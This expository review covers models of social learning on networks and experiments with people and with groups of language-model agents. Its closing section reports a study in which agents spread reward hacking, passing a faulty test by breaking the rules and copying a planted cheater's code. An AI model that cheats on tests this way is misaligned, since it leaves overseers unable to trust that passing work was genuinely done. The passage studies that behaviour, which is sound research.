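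Averagers can get stuck in a triangle, a group of three people who all see one another. Suppose none of them sees more than two outsiders. If all three guess blue, each counts three blue guesses, including her own, against at most two yellow ones, so none of them ever changes. Chandrasekhar and colleagues call such a group a clan, a group whose members each have at least as many links inside it as outside. A Bayesian in a clan can still change her guess, because she knows that her companions' repeated guesses add no new information.

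| What people did | If all were Bayesian | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clan kept a wrong guess that Bayesians would have changed | 0% | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Someone failed to copy a neighbour who saw everyone they saw, and more | 0% | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Someone reacted to a neighbour who could have had nothing new to tell them | 0% | 93.1% | 61.4% |

Some of these percentages rest on few cases, since clans had the chance to escape only 74 times in India and 33 times in Mexico. The second row is also a weaker test than the others, because a Bayesian who suspects that a neighbour is an averager has reason not to copy. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024) showed that copying is the best choice less often than the original paper stated (*A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*). The error affected one position in one of the three networks and none of the results.

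Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated the mixture of types that best explains all the guesses. They put the Bayesian share at 10% among the villagers and 50% among the students, with the rest averagers. The standard errors are 13 and 18 percentage points respectively, so the Bayesian share of the students could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. The two populations differ by only about 1.8 standard errors here, and the difference is clearer in the clan results.

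In the working paper, majority rule with equal weights matched 88% of the villagers' guesses, the versions that favour well-connected people matched about 86%, and Bayesian reasoning matched 82%. The margins are small because the rules usually predict the same guess. Even in the second round, where averagers and Bayesians should make the same guess, people in both countries guessed differently about 13% of the time.

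People learn less well by majority rule than by averaging numbers. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated majority rule on 75 village networks with signals that were right 60% of the time, and an average of 20% to 25% of households ended up permanently wrong. Evidence that people follow majorities therefore doesn't show that they would be wise in Golub and Jackson's sense. In an experiment by Corazzini and others (2012), which Banerjee and colleagues describe as a close copy of DeGroot's setting, groups of four could pass on exact numbers while trying to work out the mean of their signals. Their final estimates showed the double counting that DeGroot's rule predicts.

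People don't always double count. Chandrasekhar and colleagues report that a field experiment with Harvard undergraduates by Möbius, Phan and Szeidl (2015) supported a model in which people say where their information came from, so that listeners can discount repeats. People may fall back on averaging when sources are hard to trace.

### Equal links and a single hub

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether a dominant member makes a crowd's estimates less accurate. Online groups of 40 estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the calories in a meal. Everyone first answered alone. In the 26 groups connected by a network, people then twice saw the mean of their neighbours' answers and could revise their own. In 13 of these groups, the decentralised ones, everyone had four neighbours. In the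 other 13, the centralised ones, a randomly chosen person was the hub of a star, and the other 39 saw only that person's answer. People in eight control groups could revise without seeing anyone else's answers.

The table gives the error of the group's mean, in standard deviations of people's first answers. It separates the star networks by whether the hub's first answer was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth.

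| Group | First answers | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, hub on the truth's side | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, hub on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |

A hub can help without being accurate. If a jar holds 500 candies and the group's mean is 400, a hub who guesses 700 is further off than the group but still pulls the mean in the right direction. The hub was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth in 30 of 57 estimates, so whether the star network helped was close to chance. Choosing a better hub would have been difficult, because people who did well on one question were hardly more likely to do well on the next.

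The size of the hub's effect is about what averaging predicts. Among people whose revisions lay between their own answer and their neighbours' mean, the average weight on their own answer was 0.63 in the first revision and 0.74 in the second. If everyone in a star of 40 used these weights, the hub's first answer would have 44% of the weight in the group's mean after two revisions, compared with 2.5% under equal influence. More than 80% of revisions lay between the person's own answer and the neighbours' mean, about 9% moved away from that mean, and the rest overshot it.

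The improvement in the decentralised groups is harder to reconcile with equal influence. If everyone has four neighbours and keeps the same weight on their own answer, the weights are doubly stochastic and the group's mean can't move. Yet it moved closer to the truth in 12 of the 13 groups. Becker and colleagues found that people with larger errors revised more, even after allowing for how far they were from their neighbours. In a network like this one, long-run influence is inversely proportional to the weight a person gives to others, so someone who keeps a weight of 0.8 on their own answer has twice the influence of someone who keeps 0.6. Accurate people therefore had slightly more than an equal share of influence. Equal links protected the group from an inaccurate hub, but the group became more accurate because influence was not quite equal, and the network doesn't guarantee that the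 people who revise least will be the most accurate.

The first answers also violate an assumption behind the wisdom theorem. If 40 people guess independently and without bias, their mean should be off by about 0.12 standard deviations on average, but it was off by 0.70. Most of the error was therefore shared, and adding people with the same bias wouldn't remove it.

Network structure alone may not determine whether social influence makes a crowd more accurate. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. But Almaatouq and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 participants and concluded that structure can't be considered in isolation. They titled the later version *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect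 of social influence*. For example, if a whole crowd undercounts, equal influence preserves the undercount, while a hub who happens to guess high can correct it.

Becker and colleagues showed participants only the mean of their neighbours' answers, so participants could choose how much to trust their neighbours as a group but not which neighbours to trust. The experiment therefore can't test whether people weight their neighbours equally. Showing only the mean doesn't seem to affect the gain in accuracy, since Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found comparable improvements whether people saw all the answers or only their average.

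### Why fewer links helped

Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, had 1,040 online workers take part in sequences of 40. Each person got a private signal and guessed once which of two states was true. Before guessing, they saw each earlier guess with probability 1/4 in 130 sparse sequences and 3/4 in 130 dense ones. Someone relying on their signal alone would be right 69.2% of the time. The last eight people in each sequence beat this by 8.7 percentage points in the sparse sequences and 4.1 in the dense ones (*p* = 0.024). Dasaratha and He registered this measure before collecting the data.

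Rational agents can't produce this result. Dasaratha and He calculated that in the dense network the 40th rational agent would be right at least 97.5% of the time, so a sparse network could raise accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

Naive agents can. Suppose people treat every guess they see as if it came from a private signal alone. The second person's guess partly reflects the first person's signal, the third person's reflects both, and so on, so anyone who sees all three counts the first signal several times. More links mean more repetition. Dasaratha and He (2017), in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, analyse a version in which people report exact beliefs and the strength of each link is a number *q*. Each person's log odds are then their own evidence plus *q* times the sum of all earlier people's log odds. Working this through, each signal counts $1+q$ times as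 much as the next person's, and a long sequence ends up as accurate as the plain mean of

$$\frac{2+q}{q}$$

signals. That is 9 signals for *q* = 1/4 and 3.7 for *q* = 3/4, however many people take part. With signals as strong as those in the experiment, the sparse group would be right 93% of the time and the dense group 83%.

Real participants did much worse than that, at about 78% and 73%, so neglect of repetition isn't the only cause of their errors. In a variant of the experiment, Dasaratha and He let the first 32 people see only their own signals, so that their guesses were independent, and the last eight see some of those guesses. Accuracy was then higher with dense links (72.5%) than with sparse ones (68.2%). This supports neglect of repetition as an explanation, because extra guesses did harm only when they repeated one another. But people also gave other people's guesses far too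 little weight. In the dense version they typically saw 24 independent guesses, and following the majority would have made them right more than 90% of the time.

The experiment tests whether people fail to discount repeated information, as both naive sequential learners and DeGroot's agents do. It doesn't test DeGroot's rule of repeated averaging, since each person acts once. Dasaratha and He note that in large networks where people average repeatedly, density has no effect on what the group learns.

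Which model fits may depend on the network's complexity. Dasaratha and He cite an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which more choices matched the rational model when everyone saw all earlier choices, and more matched the naive model in a more complex network. Many choices matched neither model.

### Reluctance to change one's mind

Under-reaction to others was also the main pattern in the largest recent laboratory study of repeated guessing. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2025), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, had groups of 18 students guess between two states until nobody had changed their guess for three rounds. Signals were right 70% of the time. The study compared seven networks over 410 games.

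In the fully connected network, everyone sees all 18 first guesses, so both averagers and Bayesians would switch to the majority colour in the second round. Many people in the minority kept their own guess, although fewer did so when the majority was large. The fully connected groups still did better than any others, but not as well as either model predicts.

Groups in which one person, the hub, was linked to everybody did poorly, and did not improve when more members had correct signals. The hub could see every first guess but often stuck with his or her own signal. The others would have done best to copy the hub's second guess, but often didn't. They copied more readily when the hub had just changed guesses, which showed that the hub was paying attention to the evidence.

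Agranov and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the hub no signal and telling everyone. In one of the networks with a hub, this removed more than 70% of the mistakes that hubs with a minority signal had made, and the other participants copied the hub more often. People's trust in a neighbour therefore depends on how that neighbour behaves and on what they know about its information, whereas a DeGroot agent's weights are fixed in advance.

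### Long horizons and new evidence

In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the average weight participants gave their neighbours also fell, from 0.37 in the first revision to 0.26 in the second. As with the pair whose weights faded, whether such a group would ever agree depends on how the decline continues. If the weight keeps falling by 30% a round, some disagreement remains forever, but if it falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the group reaches consensus. Both patterns fit the two observed values almost exactly, so two revisions are too few to distinguish them.

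The groups were also far from consensus when the experiment ended, with the spread of answers in the decentralised networks down from 0.96 to 0.55 standard deviations. After one or two rounds, a person's effect on the group depends mostly on how many people see their answer. The influence vector gives their effect only in the long run. Participants in the guessing games played for longer, but they exchanged colours instead of numbers, and Agranov and colleagues found that most of the movement came in the first three rounds.

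None of these experiments gave people new private signals after the start, so they offer no evidence on how people combine a continuing stream of evidence with their neighbours' beliefs. For example, they don't show whether people average probabilities or log odds when doing so, or whether people keep enough weight on their own observations for the group to learn. They also don't show whether one informed person can teach a group of people who are slow to trust one another.

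## Do groups of language-model agents meet the conditions?

Engineers who build systems of communicating language models often assume that the models average their beliefs. In *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) decide which agents should confer by applying theorems that assume every agent moves towards the answers it hears. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas also assumed averaging, and most of the revisions people made in Becker and colleagues' experiment were consistent with it. Several research groups have now tested the assumption on language models.

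### One exchange at a time

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured the updating rule of eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contains a conversation in which the model has already given a probability for a claim, such as 20% for the claim that bats are blind. The prompt then gives another participant's estimate, say 80%, and asks for an updated figure. Dhayalkar averaged all the two-digit answers, weighted by the probabilities the model assigned to them, which avoids the noise of sampling a single answer.

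The tests combine seven starting positions, seven positions for the peer, four ways of wording the peer's message and 45 claims, of which 15 are true, 15 are popular myths and 15 are unsettled. Each model also takes 315 control tests, in which it is only asked to reconsider. The total across all models is 73,080 exchanges.

Under DeGroot's rule, an agent's new figure would stay between its old figure and its peer's, a pair with equal weights would keep the same mean, and the wording of a message would make no difference. None of these three properties held. The table's last two columns show how far a pair's mean moved, in percentage points.

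| Model | Updates outside the range | Outside the range and against the model's own drift | Updates away from the peer | Shift on true claims | Shift on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% | +22.9 | +24.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | +10.0 | +9.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% | +0.3 | −7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% | +6.9 | −2.5 |
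| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% | +10.2 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% | +10.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% | +18.7 | −8.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% | +5.0 | −8.4 |

The first column overstates the influence of peers. In one exchange out of seven, the agent and the peer held the same figure, so any appreciable change counted as leaving the range. The models also changed their figures when no peer had spoken. The second column allows for this drift by counting only the updates that left the range in the opposite direction.

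### A view that every copy shares

An agent that moves away from its peer has in effect given the peer a negative weight. Dhayalkar points out that no table of non-negative weights on the two agents can reproduce this, and concludes that the linear model has the wrong form. Many of these cases have a milder explanation. A model starts the conversation with a belief about the claim from its training, and we can treat that belief as a third participant that never updates.

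Suppose a model's built-in probability for a myth is 5%, its last stated probability was 65% and its peer states 95%. If the model weights these by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, its new probability is 59%. The model has moved away from the peer and out of the range between 65% and 95%, although every weight is positive.

The last two columns fit this account. Six of the eight models moved down on false claims and up, or hardly at all, on true ones, as a model with partial information about the answer would. The two smallest Qwen models rose by about the same amount on both, so they were agreeing with the claim whether it was true or false. The account can't explain updates that left the range against the model's own drift, but in seven of the models these were at most 13% of the total.

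For a group, such a built-in view matters more than it does for a pair. Copies of one model all share it, so they all listen to the same stubborn participant. If each gives it a weight of $c$ and its value is $u$, beliefs follow

$$x(t+1) = (1-c)\,W x(t) + c\,u.$$

The group then converges to $u$ from any starting beliefs and on any network, just as everyone on the dock ended at the stubborn leaf's 42 kg. Acemoglu and colleagues model an AI aggregator that is also a participant everyone can consult, but it learns from the group, while a built-in view stays the same.

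### From pairs to populations

Dhayalkar also ran groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds on a complete network, a ring, a star and a small-world network, which has mostly local links and a few long ones. The gap between the highest and lowest beliefs, which can never widen under averaging, widened in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the model.

Averaging predicted single steps tolerably well, with errors 1.3 to 4 times those of a rule fitted to the measured exchanges, but it predicted a group's final confidence poorly. On a false claim, groups of Qwen2.5 3B agents lowered their confidence, which brought them closer to the truth, whereas averaging would have left their mean confidence unchanged. Groups of Llama agents likewise ended at 14% confidence on false claims, but groups of Qwen2.5 7B agents ended at 73% and groups of Gemma 3 4B agents at 79%.

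Dhayalkar used the fitted rules to simulate larger populations of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. Populations based on Gemma 3 4B and the three Qwen models other than the 3B one came to believe false claims. The simulations tested only two false claims, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that people use 10% of their brains. On average over the full set of 15 myths, the beliefs of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B had drifted slightly down, but their populations' beliefs in these two myths rose. The result may therefore depend on which myths the agents discuss.

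Wording alone could change the outcome. With the same networks and starting beliefs, the simulated Qwen2.5 3B population ended at a mean belief of 30% when peers sounded certain and 61% when they sounded unsure.

Stubborn agents moved the others less than averaging predicts. Dhayalkar fixed up to a tenth of the agents at 95%, which moved the final mean by at most 15 points. If the others had averaged, giving half their weight to one random neighbour in each round, a population starting at 50% would have reached about 85%. A built-in view in the other agents would explain the difference, because it would pull them away from 95% in every round.

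Dhayalkar also reports that stubborn agents disrupted consensus, which he defines as a standard deviation below 0.12. This finding may be due partly to the definition. If the standard deviation includes the stubborn agents, and they make up a tenth of the population and hold beliefs of 95%, it exceeds 0.12 even when all the other agents share the same belief, provided that belief is below 55%.

### Does the network matter?

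The claim in Dhayalkar's title is based on a comparison of 27 simulated networks. The number of neighbours and the algebraic connectivity (zero for a disconnected network and larger for a well-connected one) explained none of the variation in the final mean. In the groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 11 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

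But the simulation would have given much the same null result if every agent had been a perfect averager. Connectivity affects how fast averagers converge, but the value they reach depends on how much influence each agent has. With 10,000 agents whose starting beliefs are unrelated to their positions, averagers would finish within a point or two of their starting mean on any of these networks, including those with hubs. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the theory. The drift and the updates outside the range are much stronger evidence, because two averagers who weight each other equally can't produce either.

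The speed of convergence is the better test of whether the network matters. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The agents exchanged written opinions, and their instructions specified how much weight to keep on their own view. A separate model scored each message from "against" to "for". Disagreement shrank exponentially, and the time it took to halve closely matched the prediction of the classical formula based on $|\lambda_2|$.

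The classical prediction, the influence-weighted mean of the starting opinions, differed from the agents' final opinions by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Yazici and colleagues sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32% of the time, no better than chance. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups discussing veganism leaned in favour.

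A shared built-in view would produce roughly this combination. If each agent gave that view a weight of only 0.05, the starting opinions would retain less than 2% of the weight after 80 rounds. Disagreement would be multiplied by $0.95|\lambda_2|$ each round, so it would shrink somewhat faster than at the classical rate of $|\lambda_2|$. This is a conjecture about the data, but it shows how the network can determine how fast the agents agree while the language model determines what they agree on.

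Networks that separate agents by opinion also slow agreement. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after every part has been replaced. Groups converged more easily when agents had many links to the other camp, but the pattern differed between the two models tested. Agents could reject an argument and move one step further away, so the design allowed negative weights.

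Groups of language-model agents on sparse networks can fail at tasks that require everyone to agree. In a test reported in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), agents could message only their neighbours, and only fully connected groups reached consensus consistently.

### Agreeing on a word

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion to Dhayalkar's. Its agents play the naming game, in which two linked agents each choose one of two words, such as "tall" or "short", and succeed if they match. Each agent bases its choice on its last five games.

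Populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents are too large to run with live models, so the researchers used tables of choice probabilities extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. The tables come from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), which found that interaction among agents can strengthen a model's bias, override it or create a new one.

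For three of the four models, fully connected populations agreed fastest, and populations in which each agent had four random neighbours were slowest. With QwQ-32B, consensus took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long with four neighbours as with full connection, depending on the word pair, and at most 1.8 times as long with 16 neighbours. Llama was the exception. For one word pair, its fully connected populations never reached consensus, but populations with four fixed neighbours per agent always did. That consensus disappeared when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the partners before every game. This differs from averaging, where full connection with equal weights can only help agreement.

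Neither word in these pairs is correct, so the study measures how long agreement takes, which word wins and how hard the result is to overturn. Dhayalkar's agents judged claims, most of which are true or false, and his analysis concerned the final mean. The two studies nearly agree on where groups end up. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. "She" beat "he" in at least 95% of fully connected runs, but "he" won between 71% and 100% of runs where each agent had four neighbours, depending on population size.

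The network matters most when some agents try to overturn a settled convention. A committed agent always uses the rival word. Under averaging, a single committed agent eventually wins the others over, but in the naming game the share of committed agents must pass a threshold. If agents followed the majority of their last five partners and 3% of partners were committed, most of those five would be committed only about once in 4,000 times. If 35% were committed, this would happen almost a quarter of the time.

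Passaro and colleagues searched for the smallest share of committed agents that flips the population at least half the time. The table gives the median on their most unequal network, which has 10,000 agents averaging 8.6 links each. The last column is calculated from the network's degrees.

| Where the committed agents sit | Share of agents needed | Their approximate share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
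| The best-connected agents (hubs) | 3% | 16% |
| Random positions | 16% | 16% |
| The least-connected agents | 35% | 16–18% |

An attacker therefore needs the fewest committed agents when they are placed at hubs, apparently because hubs take part in more conversations. If every link is equally likely to host the next game, agents take part in proportion to their number of links. On that assumption, the population flips in all three placements when committed agents fill about a sixth of the places in conversations (last column). The match is only rough, because the medians pool many models and word pairs.

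Whether full connection made a population harder to sway depended on the model. Committed agents, placed at random, had to make up 29% of a fully connected population to displace the word that Phi-4 agents preferred, but 13% when each agent had four neighbours. For Llama agents, the figures were 24% with full connection and 31% with four neighbours.

### Memory and isolated clusters

Many connected groups of language models never settle on a single convention. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 naming games, each with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents choosing among ten letters. They used eight networks, some well mixed and others tightly clustered, in which every agent had three neighbours. Agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions.

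Extending memory from 2 games to 10 raised the time to settle from 419 rounds to 615 in well-mixed networks, but cut it from 926 to 190 in clustered ones. But clustered networks often settled with several letters still in use, because settling meant that the number of letters had stopped falling. They kept more letters than well-mixed networks, and longer memory increased the number in both.

The agents chose much like a player who picks the letter its partners have recently used most. That is close to majority rule, under which the villagers' clans got stuck on a wrong colour. When the members of a cluster mostly meet each other, they keep choosing the letter that is already common there. Agents who bridged two clusters had the lowest success rates because they kept encountering both letters.

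A system that chooses who talks to whom can create such clusters itself. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, paired agents in groups of ten only when their preferences were similar. With Qwen2.5 32B, none of 126 runs reached consensus, even though every agent talked in every round and remembered earlier games. Under other pairing rules, agents with the same memory always reached consensus.

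Saab and Abdallah then replaced the arbitrary labels with answers to exam questions. Six copies of Qwen2.5 7B discussed 100 hard questions under four pairing rules. Average accuracy stayed between 33.3% and 34.1%. When similar agents were paired, the group agreed on the right answer in 8% of runs and on a wrong one in 18%. With random pairing, the figures were 14% and 28%. Better mixing therefore led to more agreement on both right and wrong answers but hardly improved accuracy.

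Denser connections can improve accuracy modestly, though. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups of GPT-3.5 agents who listened mostly to their peers were right 70% of the time on a ring and 75% when fully connected.

### What an agent sees and what influences it

DeGroot's weights describe both whom an agent hears and how much each voice counts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, separate the two, because a model may see many messages and use only a few. They give each source *j* a score $s_{ij}$ for reader *i*, which is the source's visible weight times its centrality in the network. The realised weights are then

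$$C_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is the width of attention. Suppose three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At $\beta = 1$ these are also the weights. At $\beta = 0.3$ the leading source gets 81%, and at $\beta = 3$ each source gets between 29% and 39%.

Liu and colleagues prove that if attention is narrow enough and nearly all agents give the most weight to the same agent, a group of any size is no more accurate than an equally weighted average of eight readings. If links are two-way, the weights approach equal-neighbour weights as attention widens, but these still favour well-connected agents. The proposed remedy gives each source a penalty, which rises when the source gets more than its share of attention and lowers its weight with every reader. Each round of penalty changes is one step of Sinkhorn scaling, so the weights approach a doubly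 stochastic matrix.

In one experiment, 24 Qwen2.5 7B agents each held a different clue to a puzzle, and a confident agent with the wrong answer sat at the hub. Moving from narrow to wide attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. At narrow attention, the pricing rule raised accuracy from 10% to 61% during the discussion. Removing the misleading agent also eliminated the collapse in accuracy.

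However, the researchers' program set the width of attention by showing each agent only the sources that made up 90% of its realised weight. The experiment therefore shows how a narrow filter affects a group, but it doesn't measure how narrow a model's own attention is.

In another test, agents estimated an unknown number from private signals, and the predicted weighted average explained 74% of the variation in the groups' estimates. The agents ran on Qwen2.5 7B, the same model that strayed far from averaging in Dhayalkar's tests. A possible reason for the difference is that the model could not have had its own opinion about an arbitrary number.

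Peers' influence may also depend on how many of them agree. Under averaging, each additional peer who holds a belief adds the same influence if the weights are equal. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) found that adoption instead followed an S-shaped curve, with few agents adopting a claim until enough peers endorsed it. They also found that claims spread further on clustered networks than on random ones, and that a consensus was much harder to remove than to establish.

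*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports similar curves for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased, while the model's own bias tended to weaken. If that holds generally, a model's own bias would matter less in a large group than tests on pairs suggest.

### Frontier models

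None of these studies measures the full updating rule of a frontier model. Dhayalkar's method needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which the developers of the largest models often withhold. Size alone is a poor guide to how a model will behave, since his populations of Qwen2.5 7B agents accepted myths that populations of 3B agents rejected. The naming-game results come mostly from older or smaller models, although Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the same choice in 95% of the 240 decisions that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave them both.

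The closest evidence on recent models is about copied behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. In networks of 256 agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

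How the agents used a neighbour's work depended heavily on its label. In a smaller test on the same model, 96% of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted in the record. With one added line about an audit reversing the acceptance, 68% copied it. Responses also varied between models, as in Dhayalkar's tests. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.
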